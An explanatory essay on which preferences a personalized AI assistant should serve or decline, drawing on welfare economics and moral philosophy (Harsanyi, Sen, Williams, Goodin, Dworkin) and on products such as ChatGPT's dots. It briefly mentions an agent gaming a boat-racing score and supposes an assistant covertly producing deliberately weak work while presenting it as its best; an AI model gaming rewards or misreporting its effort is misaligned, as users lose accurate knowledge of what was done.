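# Which user preferences should a personalized AI decline to serve?

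## What it means for a personal AI to serve or decline a preference

A personalized AI assistant adapts its answers and actions to what one user has told it, has done before and seems to like. Most requests are ordinary, such as a shorter summary or a window seat. But some are cruel, some rest on a mistake, and some come from people who have learned not to ask for much. Political philosophers and welfare economists (who study how to judge whether one state of society is better than another) have argued for decades over whether wants like these should count. The companies that build assistants now face a practical version of this problem, because someone has to decide when the assistant does what its user wants and when it does something else.

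Suppose four people send requests to the same assistant. A man wants a message that will make a former colleague feel worthless, timed for the night before she starts a new job. His only gain would be the thought of her reading it. A woman asks the assistant to move her savings into an account that she wrongly believes has government deposit insurance. A hotel cleaner wants help writing a polite note accepting a contract without paid vacation. She has never had a job that offered it, and she doesn't think people like her get it. A retired man wants a timetable for counting the blades of grass on his lawn.

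A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether stated or shown in a choice. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from what the person does. An *informed preference* is what the person would prefer if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well about them. The saver's request points to the new account, but if she wants safety, her informed preference is for the old one. The man with the lawn probably has the same preference under every definition and, uncomfortably, the man with the grudge may too.

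### How an assistant adapts to one person

The simplest kind of personalization uses only what the user types, such as recommending nearby restaurants to somebody who mentions living in Chicago's Wicker Park. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes methods that go further. Users can write standing instructions about tone and background, which the software attaches to every prompt. Long-term memory stores old chats, or summaries of them, and feeds the useful pieces back to the model in later sessions without changing the model itself. Developers may also run other models over a user's behavior to build a profile of likely tastes, stored as a long string of numbers. Users can revise instructions they wrote more easily than they can correct a profile they have never seen.

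Developers can also train a model on one user's feedback, such as her choices between pairs of answers. In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) define the goal using a reward function r(x, y, u), which scores how well an answer y to an input x satisfies the preferences of user u. For each user, the developer looks for the policy (the rule by which the model produces answers) that maximizes the expected score, E[r(x, y, u)].

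The formula counts only u's satisfaction, so a brisk tone and a wounding message both raise the score if they satisfy u. It doesn't account for the woman who would receive the message, so any protection for her has to come from some other part of the system. One user also rarely gives enough feedback to learn from, so developers often pool feedback from people who seem alike. The preference an assistant serves may then partly reflect what strangers who resemble its user want.

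Commercial assistants already do much of this. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), the standard version of ChatGPT draws on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user connects it, Gmail. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the score for adherence to user preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, which still leaves plenty of room for acting on the wrong preference.

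When a chatbot gets a preference wrong, it usually produces a bad paragraph, which the user can ignore. She has less chance to ignore a mistake by an agent that acts on her behalf. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's dots, launched in September 2026, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. In December, the company extended them from a $100-a-month plan to a $20 one. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with what ChatGPT's memory holds about the user, then learns how she likes to work. It also looks for things to do without being asked. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once she approves.

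Users decide what a dot may do alone, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (2026) reports that each purchase through the company's new payment wallet, available at first to US subscribers to the more expensive plan, needs a Face ID check. Even so, the stakes are higher when an AI can act. With a plain chatbot, the man with the grudge must still copy and send the message himself, and he may change his mind first. An agent with access to his email can send it for him, and an agent with access to the saver's bank can empty her insured account before she has reread the terms of the new one.

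### Six possible targets for alignment

AI researchers use *alignment* to mean the work of making AI systems pursue what people want or value. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) separates six different aims that fit this description, mostly with a single person and a single AI in mind. The table applies them to the woman with the savings.

| Target | What the AI does | The savings transfer |
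|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user literally tells it to do | Moves the money |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means by the instruction | Stops, if she has made clear that she wants insurance |
| Revealed preferences | What her behavior shows that she prefers | Depends on her past choices between safety and return |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Leaves the money, if safety matters most to her |
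| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for her | Protects her finances, even if she would rather gamble |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | Depends on whose principles the AI follows |

An AI that follows instructions literally can give its user what they asked for rather than what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. Gabriel adds a modern example of an AI agent in a boat-racing game that got a high score by going around in circles and never finished the race. The user's intentions are a better guide, but a person can intend something foolish or vicious, and a fast system may face choices about which its user has formed no intention.

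Revealed preferences look attractive because behavior is observable and economists have long worked with it, but they also have technical problems. Many different sets of goals could explain the same behavior, so an observer has to assume something about how rational people are before inferring what they want. Ordinary behavior is also a poor guide to what people want in rare situations, such as emergencies.

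Gabriel's deeper worry is that it is unclear why revealed preferences should have any authority over what an AI does. People prefer things that harm them because they don't foresee the effect, have an addiction, care far too little about next year, or want to hurt themselves. The saver is a mild example. Some people also want to control what others do in private or, like the man with the grudge, to see another person suffer. An AI that acted on such wishes automatically would restrict or injure people who had no say. Preferences also adapt to deprivation. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote that a person after a life of misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than somebody who grew up with more. So the cleaner's modest request is weak evidence of what she would want if she had better options, and weaker evidence of what she deserves. Gabriel warns that an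 AI guided by such preferences could act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

These objections don't all have the same solution. Ignorance and adaptation make a person's behavior a poor guide to what she would want in better conditions, so a better way of inferring preferences might help the saver and perhaps the cleaner. But the malicious man wants what he appears to want, so inferring his preferences more accurately would not help his former colleague.

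None of the three objections applies to the retired man. Gabriel also considers a stricter notion of rationality, under which spending one's life counting blades of grass, at the cost of health and relationships, is irrational because the goal is worthless. He sets it aside because people disagree about whether reason can rank goals and, if it can, which goals are worthwhile. He prefers principles that combine direction by the user with fixed limits, such as John Stuart Mill's rule that people may act as they wish unless they harm others. This leaves open who chooses the principles.

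Much of the research has relied on preferences instead. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four heavily cited papers, and kept the 94 in which aligning AI with values was a central concern. Two members of the team read each one. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described "values". In 82%, preferences stood in for values, while 9% worked from principles. Some form of utility maximization, which treats what people want as a quantity to maximize, appeared in 87%. Only 9% specified whose values they meant. The team that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions was explicit about this, writing that it had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly its labelers and researchers.

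The review probably overstates how much the whole field relies on preferences, because three of its four starting papers are about training models on human feedback, and papers that cite them will tend to use the same method. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of about 85% between readers, but their figures for the separate questions average nearer 70%. The finding about preferences is more reliable than the one about definitions, since readers agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper worked from preferences or principles and 75.1% of the time on whether it defined values at all.

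*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) uses the term "preferentist" for approaches that assume that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that developers make AI safe by aligning it with human preferences.

### Why an assistant starts by serving

A person's preferences can be the right starting point for an assistant even if they are a poor final standard. John Harsanyi, an economist and utilitarian, made the classic argument in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), writing that when we decide what is good or bad for somebody, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He called this principle *preference autonomy*.

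Harsanyi concluded that a person's good depends on what that person wants by finding fault with the alternatives. Nineteenth-century utilitarians measured a person's good by pleasure, but people often care more about a result than about the feeling it brings. Someone who gives a friend a present, for example, mainly wants the friend to be pleased. The philosopher G. E. Moore measured it by worthwhile states of mind, such as those involved in art or friendship. Harsanyi replied that people plainly have other aims as well, and that he could not see how anyone would prove that they ought not to. On his account, saying that a man wants something bad for him makes sense only if it means that the thing conflicts with what he wants at some deeper level.

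He therefore distinguished a person's *manifest* preferences, which show in behavior, from their *true* preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. True preferences in this sense are the same as informed preferences.

Getting from this account of what is good for people to a rule for assistants takes one more short step. An assistant's job is to help its user, and what helps her is judged by what she wants, which she usually knows better than the assistant can infer from its profile of her. The assistant therefore has to justify declining a request, but the user, like the man with the lawn, doesn't have to explain why she made it.

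Readers who reject Harsanyi's principle can reach much the same conclusion. Gabriel points out that the most widespread accounts of well-being include goods that people can assess more objectively than satisfied desire, such as health, education and autonomy. An assistant that overrode its user for the sake of her health would be taking away some of her autonomy, and it would need to be fairly sure that the benefit to her health justified the loss.

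The presumption has a weakness, because Harsanyi's standard is the true preference and an assistant has only the manifest one to go on. Usually it has no reason to suspect that the two differ. When they clearly differ, as with the saver, preference autonomy itself becomes a reason to hold off on serving the manifest preference.

### What is good, what counts and what to help with

Arguments about preferences tend to mix three questions: what is good for a person, what should count when we judge a society, and what an assistant may help with. Harsanyi touches on all three within two pages. He holds that a person's true preferences determine what is good for her. He also counts these preferences in *social utility*, his measure of how well a society is doing, but excludes antisocial ones such as sadism and envy. And he considers it absurd to say that we have the same obligation to help people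 with "utterly unreasonable wants" as with reasonable ones.

These questions can have different answers. As Gabriel notes, stealing may be in my interest, but I am not entitled to steal, and an assistant is not entitled to plan the theft for me. A patient's wish for a scarce drug deserves full weight when we judge a health system, but his assistant should not forge a prescription to get it for him sooner. Conversely, a city choosing a site for a stadium can ignore how much one club's supporters would enjoy seeing their rivals go without, but an assistant might help one of those supporters write a rude song about it. An evening of bad television may do a man no good, but few people would want his assistant to refuse to find it for him.

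Leaving a preference out of a sum is different from declining to help with it. An economist who gives somebody's envy a weight of zero does not stop that person from doing anything, but an assistant that declines is refusing a particular user, perhaps over something she cannot easily do without its help. Reasons that justify leaving a preference out may therefore be too weak to justify declining to serve it. Harsanyi's remark about unreasonable wants supports only a weaker duty to help, which leaves the helper free to help or refuse.

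Whether an assistant should help also depends on its role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose holding AI systems to standards that suit their social role. A travel agent books vacations that she would hate, and a pharmacist checks a prescription before filling it. Neither needs a full theory of the good life to know which requests to check more closely. An assistant that books trips and orders medicine may need some of the standards of each role.

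### From full help to refusal

An assistant's responses to a preference range from full help to refusal. With full help, the retired man gets a good timetable and no remark about hobbies. The next step is help with information, where the assistant does the job and adds a fact the user may not know. For example, it might write the cleaner's acceptance as warmly as she wants and mention that applicants sometimes ask for paid vacation before they sign.

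A remark beside the finished draft is soon enough for an unsent note, but too late for a bank transfer. Learning about the missing insurance after the money has gone would correct the saver's belief but leave her with a problem. The assistant would therefore have to tell her before it acts and wait for a reply, which amounts to asking, the next step along. Waiting causes little trouble in a live chat, but when an agent works through the night, the job may still be undone in the morning. That is a reason to ask seldom and about things that matter.

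A personal AI can ask whether the user consents to an action, or it can ask about the facts and aims behind her request. The refund approval and the Face ID check in OpenAI's products confirm consent. They would catch a purchase that the user never wanted, but they wouldn't help the saver, who would approve the transfer at once, or the former colleague, whose tormentor would approve just as fast. A question could help the saver only if it concerned her facts or her aims, such as whether the money needs to be insured.

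Partial help means doing only some of the task. If the man has a real grievance behind his spite, the assistant could help him explain it without the abuse. It could also write a message and leave him to send it, though if the message is cruel, this may change only who sends it. Refusal means doing none of the task and saying so. If the assistant instead wrote a deliberately weak message and passed it off as its best work, the man would not know that it had declined, so he could not object or take his request elsewhere.

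## Preferences for other people to suffer

A *malicious preference* is a wish for someone else to suffer harm or do badly, for its own sake. A man who wants his former colleague to feel worthless has one. Many ordinary wants also leave other people worse off, but only as a side effect. A successful job application usually disappoints other applicants, and an assistant that refused to disappoint anyone could not help people apply for jobs.

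A rough test is whether the person would still want the same thing if it harmed no one. A runner who wants to win needs the others to lose, but she would be happy for them all to run their best races and finish a second behind her. A landlord who turns down the heating to save on fuel would do it just as gladly if his tenants stayed warm. His indifference to their discomfort may make him more dangerous than the man with the grudge, but he isn't trying to make them uncomfortable. The person who wrote the cruel message does want to hurt someone, and would have no use for the message if it couldn't.

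Justified anger is hard to tell from malice, because an angry person may also want somebody to suffer. A cook whose manager has pocketed her tips wants him to pay a fine and to feel the loss. But her wish depends on what he did. If she learned that faulty payroll software had lost the tips, she would stop wanting him fined, whereas a malicious person tends to find another reason to want him punished. Many people have both motives at once, and the cook may too.

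Harsanyi used a wider term, *antisocial preferences*, for sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he concedes that these may well be a person's true preferences in his sense, so if they should not count, it must be for some reason other than that the person is mistaken.

### Two societies with the same total

*Welfarism* is the view that we should judge states of affairs only by how well off people are in them, whatever the source of their satisfaction. Sen's best-known objection to it, which Chang (2000) retells in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, compares two states of a society made up of one poor person and one rich person. The poor person starts with 4 units of well-being and the rich person with 10. In the first state, the government taxes the rich person and gives the money to the poor one, which leaves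 the rich person with 8 units and the poor person with 7. In the second, the government leaves the money alone and lets the poor person torture the rich one. The poor person enjoys this so much that they end up with the same levels of well-being as in the first state.

Both totals are higher than the original 14. A welfarist has to rank the two states equally, because only the figures count on this view. Sen concluded that we also need to know where people's satisfaction comes from.

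A welfarist could object that torture would never produce those figures, because the victim would lose far more than the torturer gained. That is surely right when there is one torturer. But if a victim loses 100 units and each hostile onlooker gains 0.5, the onlookers' combined gain exceeds the victim's loss once there are more than 200 of them.

Giving malicious satisfaction less weight doesn't solve the problem unless the weight is zero. If each unit of it gets a positive weight w, the harm counts as a net gain once there are more than 200/w onlookers. A weight of 0.1 raises the threshold to 2,000, and a weight of 0.01 raises it to 20,000. A humiliating video can reach that many viewers in an afternoon. Chang makes the same point about genocide: if the persecutors' satisfaction has any positive weight, a high enough ratio of persecutors to victims would make the killing count as a net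 gain.

Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism (the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being), described a less violent version in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). A society contains a small racial minority that does nobody any particular harm, but the other citizens are so prejudiced that they find the sight of these people, and even knowing they are around, very disagreeable. If the minority is small enough and the prejudice severe enough, removing them may produce the most total well-being. Williams also supposed that campaigns to change the majority's feelings would be slow and ineffective, so a utilitarian can't simply recommend education instead.

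*Evil Pleasure is Good for You!* (Law, 2008) argues that people are bothered by counting even a single sadist's enjoyment as good, since the act would then be slightly closer to permissible if he enjoyed himself slightly more. Imagining a crowd of sadists only makes the problem more vivid.

Some philosophers deny that the sadist gains anything. Robert Adams, for example, holds that enjoyment adds to a person's well-being only if he is enjoying something excellent. Law responds with the example of the small pleasure of throwing a ball of paper into a bin from across the room. A life made up of such pleasures would be a poor one, but of two otherwise identical lives, the one that includes the pleasure is a little better. He then imagines two hardened sadists near a public torture. One watches and enjoys it, while the other walks past without noticing. Neither could become any more depraved,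 so it is hard to say how the one who watched is worse off.

If Law is right, an assistant that refused to help the man with the grudge could not honestly tell him the refusal was for his own good, because he would have enjoyed sending the message. The reason to decline would have to be the message's effect on his colleague, or a moral argument that his kind of enjoyment should not count.

### The case for counting every satisfaction

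J. J. C. Smart, who wrote the defense of utilitarianism in the same book as Williams, accepted that sadistic pleasure counts. He imagined a universe whose only conscious being is delighted by the false belief that others exist and are in torment. Smart saw nothing bad in this delight, because no one suffers. He thought we recoil from the deluded sadist because sadists in our world nearly always do harm, and we have come to dislike the state of mind along with its results. Similarly, a child who got an electric shock at every taste of cheese would grow up disgusted by cheese. Smart was not troubled by readers who disagreed, because he expected the harm in every actual case to give both sides enough reason to oppose sadism.

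R. M. Hare reached a similar position from an account of moral reasoning. He held that anyone making a moral judgment must imagine being each person affected, with that person's desires, and give all of those desires equal weight. A sadist's desire therefore counts too, in proportion to its strength. Hare gave three reasons why this reasoning will almost never favor the sadist. The victim's suffering is normally more intense than the sadist's pleasure, the sadist can often find a substitute pleasure or even a cure, and letting sadists do as they like has enormous side effects.

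Hare also distrusted invented examples. He separated the principles people use every day, often under stress and with little information, from the slower thinking that someone with all the facts could use to choose those principles. He held that parents should raise children to find cruelty repugnant, because that principle works well in the situations children will actually meet. For Hare, the principle's failure to fit a philosopher's imaginary arena of spectators is no objection to the theory that recommends it.

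These replies work quite well against the lone sadist but less well against a crowd. Chang points out that nobody in the crowd needs an extraordinary desire, because we can keep each person's hostility the same and add more people. He also doubts that all the troubling cases are exotic. When a government is considering a segregation policy or an immigration restriction, and the other costs and benefits are close, the satisfaction of prejudiced voters could decide the outcome. Even if our intuitions are unreliable in strange cases, Hare would still have to show that they are wrong in this one.

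Some experimental evidence suggests that mild hostility is common. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) describes an experiment with anonymous groups of four. The players made money by betting, and the experimenters gave some of them an unearned advantage. Each player could then pay to destroy the others' money, at a price of 2% to 25% of the amount destroyed. About 62% of the players did so, and together they destroyed roughly half of the groups' earnings.

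Some of the burning was probably not malicious. Disadvantaged players mainly targeted people with unearned gains, which looks more like a protest about fairness, and others may have burned money because they expected others to burn theirs. Giving people the option to destroy money also encourages them to use it. Still, a majority paid to make strangers poorer with no material gain to themselves, and the numbers problem requires only that many people have a weak preference for somebody else's loss.

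### Why goodwill doesn't extend to malice

Harsanyi was a utilitarian too, but he gave malice a weight of zero. In a later response to Hare, which Chang quotes, he observed that with enough Nazis for each Jew, Hare's method would end up recommending mass murder. His own argument for leaving antisocial preferences out takes only a paragraph in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. Spelled out, it goes like this:

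1. Our moral duties to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy.
2. No amount of goodwill toward one person can oblige me to help him hurt somebody else out of sheer malice.
3. I therefore have no duty to help satisfy a malicious preference.
4. If nobody has a duty to help satisfy a preference, it has no claim to a place in social utility.
5. Social utility therefore leaves malicious preferences out.

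The exclusion covers only a person's preferences for others to suffer. Harsanyi says that someone who bears ill will remains a member of the moral community, though "not with his whole personality". His other preferences, such as for a pay raise or a working elevator, count as much as anyone's.

A follower of Hare would reject the argument's starting point, because Hare bases morality on impartiality between desires, not on goodwill. The claim about what goodwill can require is also open to question. If I am fond of the man and he would enjoy his colleague's misery, my fondness might seem to give me some reason to help him, though my concern for her outweighs it. In an example from Law, a superhero catches criminals and never uses more force than he must, but he enjoys the pain he causes them. His enjoyment leaves the criminals no worse off, and someone who wished him well might be glad of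 it.

Harsanyi has a fair answer, since the goodwill in his argument is general and covers the colleague as much as the man. That goodwill can include being glad that the superhero enjoys a job somebody has to do, but it can't so easily include helping to cause an injury because somebody wants it. The link between what people have a duty to help with and what belongs in the total is weaker, and he doesn't defend it. He also admitted that his theory was unfinished. The German philosopher Leonard Nelson had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests without offering a clear test for the difference. Harsanyi said that a satisfactory theory of it would be a major advance, but left that for another occasion.

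Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, gave a different argument for a similar exclusion. He argued that a consistent utilitarian would regard the majority's disgust at a harmless minority as irrational and would try to discount it if he noticed it in himself, so it would be odd for him to give it full weight in his neighbors. Williams concluded that utilitarians should give no weight to discomfort that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. This argument applies better to prejudice than to a private grudge, which may not rest on any view at all.

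### Laundering a preference

The political philosopher Robert Goodin calls leaving certain preferences out of a decision "laundering" them. *Laundering Preferences*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (Goodin, 1995), starts from a problem like Sen's: utility figures alone don't distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging his sadism. Many writers conclude that we need rights to protect victims. Goodin compares rights to a filter on outputs, because all wishes count in the decision but rights block certain results. He prefers an input filter, which removes certain wishes before they are added up.

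His reason is that counting a bad wish can insult its target even when the wish is outweighed. If officials weigh a group's humiliation against the pleasure others would take in it, and decide against humiliating the group, they have still treated that pleasure as a reason. This argument is persuasive for a legislature, whose deliberations are public and carry some official respect. It is less persuasive for a private chat that the former colleague will never see. But the company behind an assistant usually publishes rules for it, and a rule that her misery is worth causing if the user would enjoy it enough would insult anyone who read it.

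Goodin looks for reasons to launder that come from the person's own wants. Three might apply to the man with the grudge. His choice may not reflect his settled preferences, because he is drunk or has just read about her new job. He may be willing to give up sending such messages if nobody sends them to him. Or he may dislike his own spite and wish he could get rid of it.

Goodin also has a cleverer argument, which he takes from Jon Elster's reading of Hegel. A master who treats his slave like cattle gets no satisfaction from the slave's recognition, since cattle can't give it. Similarly, a sadist enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog only because people recognize that a man has greater dignity. If public policy treated men like dogs, he would lose that pleasure. Goodin infers that the sadist's own desires imply a wish for public policy to respect human dignity.

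This argument probably proves less than Goodin hopes. The sadist depends on human dignity surviving in general, but one more cruel message will not abolish it, so he can want everyone else to respect his colleague while he does not. Goodin's other reasons don't apply to a man who is sober, likes his spite and fears no retaliation. For him, Goodin falls back on a reason that holds whatever else the man wants. He quotes Harsanyi as saying that sympathy can't require anyone to help sadists cause needless suffering, even if a very large number of them would enjoy it.

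### From a total to a request for help

Arguments about what counts toward social utility apply to an assistant only indirectly. Harsanyi's argument needs much less adjustment because it is already about helping. He reaches the conclusion that matters for an assistant in his third step, before he discusses social utility. A reader can therefore think the man's enjoyment counts toward social utility and still agree that nobody has to help him get it.

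That still leaves the assistant free to help. The other reason to refuse is that the message would hurt the former colleague, and general goodwill covers her too. Since the user's wish to hurt her gives the assistant no reason to help, the harm doesn't have to be very large to justify refusing. A blunt message that the user needed to send, perhaps to get back a loan, might cause her the same distress and still deserve help, because he would have a legitimate aim.

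The numbers problem also arises, less visibly, when an assistant with many users judges each request separately. Suppose that a thousand people each ask for a jeering message to send to the same woman, and that the messages together harm her by 100 units. Each message then does an average of 0.1 units of harm, while its sender gains 0.5. If malicious enjoyment counted in full, the assistant would approve all thousand requests, because each would look like a small net gain. With a tenfold discount, each sender's gain would fall to 0.05 and the assistant would decline, but it would approve the requests again if there were ten thousand senders and the total harm stayed the same. If the enjoyment counts for nothing, the assistant declines every request and doesn't need to know how many other people are sending messages.

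As Goodin describes laundering, officials disregard certain votes or demands, but they don't force anyone to act against his will or stop people from having or voicing perverse wishes. By analogy, an assistant can decline the task and leave the man to write the message himself. The analogy doesn't support reporting him, lecturing him about his character or later refusing to help with his taxes.

### Harmless spite, ordinary greed and real grievances

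The simplest hard case is a spiteful wish that leads to a harmless act. A woman might ask for a training plan because she wants to see her brother's face when she beats him at the local 10k, or a man might want to grow better roses than his neighbor just to annoy him. Under Harsanyi's argument, an assistant has no duty to serve the spite, but these acts do next to no harm, so general goodwill gives it almost no reason to refuse. Refusing to discuss roses on these grounds would be ridiculous. The same reasoning applies to a furious letter that its author means to burn, and to most cruelty in fiction, though how people may treat AI models is a separate question. Smart's deluded sadist is the extreme example, because a person can find him horrible even though there is no victim to protect.

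A rule that excludes only malicious preferences does not cover harm done out of greed or carelessness. The landlord may ask for a letter that frightens a family into leaving by falsely claiming they have no legal right to stay. He wants the higher rent and bears them no ill will. The rule would leave his preference in place, yet the family may lose far more than the former colleague would from an ugly message. An assistant therefore needs another reason to decline, such as the family's right not to be cheated out of their home. The exclusion of malice was never meant to cover such cases, and companies that treated it as their main protection for third parties would miss much of the harm that people do to each other for money.

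Resentment is the most problematic item on Harsanyi's list. The list makes no exception for people who have been robbed, so taken literally it would exclude the cook's wish to see her manager fined, along with the anger of anyone who has suffered discrimination. Harsanyi's premises don't support this. Goodwill toward the cook, and toward whoever works for the manager next, gives us good reason to help her recover the money and make him answer for taking it. It is better to keep Harsanyi's argument and correct the list so that it excludes resentment only when the wish to hurt someone is unconnected to any wrong.

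Hare counts the envy and hatred that inequality produces among its harms, and so as a reason for more equal distribution. This is an advantage of his approach, because if we ignored all such feelings, as Harsanyi's list would have us do, we might lose useful evidence that something is unfair. The disadvantaged players in the burning experiment may have been providing such evidence.

An assistant can help the cook by separating the complaint from the revenge. It can set out the dates and amounts, find the office that handles wage theft, and make the letter as angry as the facts justify. If she also wants to write to the manager's teenage daughter about what kind of man her father is, the assistant should decline that part, because the daughter took nothing and hurting her would not get the money back.

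### "I'd do it anyway"

The man with the grudge could also argue that he will send something cruel tonight whether or not the assistant helps, so it may as well check the spelling. If he would send it anyway, his colleague gets hurt regardless, and a refusal seems to protect nobody.

Williams's essay describes two people who hear a similar plea. George, an unemployed chemist, is offered a job in weapons research. He objects to the work, but he knows that a keener man will take the job if he doesn't. Jim, a visitor to a South American town, can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one. If he refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot them all. Williams complains that utilitarians treat Pedro's actions as just another result of Jim's choice and ignore Pedro's own intentions. If Jim refused and Pedro's captain said this left him no alternative, Williams writes, the captain would be lying.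 Even so, Williams suspects that Jim should probably shoot, and he thinks it would be wrong to tell George that he has to take the job.

His reason is integrity. A person's deepest commitments are part of what makes his actions his own, and he can't be expected to drop them whenever other people's plans change which action would have the best outcome. It is unclear whether an assistant has commitments in this sense, so the argument may not apply to it. But the comparison is still useful, because Jim could make the outcome much better by taking part and the assistant could not. The man with the grudge himself says his colleague will suffer just as much without the assistant's help.

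His account is also hard to believe. A fluent message can hurt more than a clumsy one, and people who have to write their own abuse sometimes give up. Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism gives another reason for doubt. He thought we should judge a moral rule by what would happen if everyone knew about it, including how it would change their expectations and incentives. If people knew that an assistant would help with anything a user claimed he would do anyway, users would make that claim, including many who would otherwise have done nothing.

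An assistant should take the plea more seriously if the man has already written a message that contains his colleague's home address and a threat. If the assistant persuades him to remove them, the colleague may be safer than if it had refused to look at the message. That is closer to Jim's position. The assistant can do this while telling the man that it won't make the insults sharper.

### Judging by motive or by effect

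These cases are hard to judge by a single standard, because some depend on what the user wants and others on what happens to somebody else. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, deals with a similar conflict by judging motives and consequences separately. He imagines one person who makes a great sacrifice to try to save a dying man, but uses the wrong method and hastens the death. Another tries to kill somebody for fun and, by an unlikely accident, does some good. Most people think better of the would-be rescuer. Ng, who defends welfarism, says that we can call the rescuer's motive good and its consequences bad, and he then limits welfarism to judging consequences.

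An assistant has to settle on one response, so it has to reconcile the two verdicts. When the harm would be serious, the likely effect should usually decide. The former colleague is no less hurt if the sender is merely thoughtless, and instructions for poisoning a dog are dangerous whoever asks for them. Motive has a more limited role. A malicious motive removes the weight that the user's wish would normally have, which makes a difference when the harm is modest. Motive is also evidence about effects. Giving out somebody's new address is harmless if an old friend is asking but could be fatal if a violent ex-husband is.

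An assistant often has little idea whether a user intends harm. Some people say they could kill their boss and then ask for help with a spreadsheet, while others have learned not to mention a grudge. If assistants relied mainly on what users admit about their motives, they would refuse candid users and help more careful ones, who may well have worse intentions. An assistant that remembers a year of conversations has more to go on than a single message, but researchers have found that what a model remembers about a user can also make it more willing to grant harmful requests. A reassuring history shows only what the user has chosen to talk about, and even someone who is usually kind can occasionally want to hurt another person.

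When a user says plainly that he wants to hurt someone, an assistant can believe him and decline the part of the request that would help him do it. When it can only guess at his motive and little is at stake, it should help without voicing suspicion, because most people who want a sharp reply to a rude email aren't trying to make anyone suffer. If a lot is at stake, it can ask what the information is for, though the user may lie. For requests like the one for the address, it may do better to offer help that is safe under either motive. For example, it could help the user write a letter for a mutual friend to pass on, which lets the woman decide whether to reply.

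## Preferences about how other people live and what they get

People often want things for or from other people without wishing anyone harm. A mother wants her grown son to go to church, a manager wants her friend to get the promotion, and a man who never swims wants his town to build a pool because he admires athletes. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called these *external preferences*, meaning preferences about what other people get or how they live. He argued that a government should ignore them when it adds up what its citizens want. External preferences include malicious ones but also many that come from love, so a rule against all of them needs a stronger justification than a rule against malice.

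### The law school applicant

Dworkin drew the distinction in *The DeFunis Case*, a 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books about two men rejected by law schools. The University of Texas rejected a Black applicant named Sweatt in 1945 because state law allowed only white students. The University of Washington rejected DeFunis, who was Jewish, in 1970, although his grades and test scores would have got him in if he had belonged to one of the minority groups the school favored. Dworkin thought that only Sweatt had suffered an injustice. Many lawyers thought the two men's claims had to succeed or fail together, so Dworkin had to explain how the cases differed.

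Texas could have claimed that segregation satisfied more people than it disappointed, which was probably true in 1945. Dworkin responded by asking what those people wanted. A white applicant might want a whites-only school because he would face less competition. That is a *personal preference*, a wish for some good or opportunity of his own. He might also want it because he has contempt for Black people and dislikes seeing the races mix, which is an *external preference*. Many applicants would have had both, and counting the people who favored segregation can't separate the two.

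Texas could also have offered a more respectable defense for excluding Black students. Dworkin imagines an admissions committee with no prejudice of its own. It reasons that the state needs commercial lawyers, that firms would lose clients if they hired Black lawyers, and that alumni would stop donating if the school admitted a Black student. Though these claims may have been accurate, Dworkin rejects this argument along with the cruder one because it depends on other people's contempt. Landlords and employers still make the same argument when they blame their customers for their own discrimination.

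### Double counting and undercounting

Dworkin described using external preferences as a form of double counting. In one example, a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theater. Suppose 40 residents want to swim and 45 want to see plays. Another 15 would use neither, but they admire athletes or think the theater is immoral. If the town counts only what people want for themselves, the theater wins 45 to 40. If it also counts the other 15, the pool wins 55 to 45 because some residents think better of swimmers than of theatergoers. Dworkin held that adding up preferences is fair only if a person's chances don't depend on other people's esteem.

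The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody in such a case counts twice. He argued that each of the 15 counts once, and that a town that ignored them would undercount them. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin answered that preferences are not like votes, because a person can report an extra preference and keep all his others, whereas giving away his only vote leaves him none for himself.

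Whether this answer works depends on how the town counts preferences. Suppose a gardener wants a public greenhouse with a strength of 10 and also wants the pool, for the swimmers' sake, with a strength of 5. She adds 15 units to the total, while a neighbor who cares only about the greenhouse adds 10. If the town drops her 5 units for the pool, she still has as much influence as he does. But suppose instead that each resident has 10 points to divide, and she puts 7 on the greenhouse and 3 on the pool. If the town discards the 3, she has less influence than her neighbor, and Hart's complaint is fair.

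Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, defends something close to the points system. He asks whether you would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or get a boost to your career. Someone could choose the forest without believing it would make her own life go better, and a planner who recorded only her career would misrepresent her. Sobel proposes that each person, once informed, should decide where to put the moral weight she is owed.

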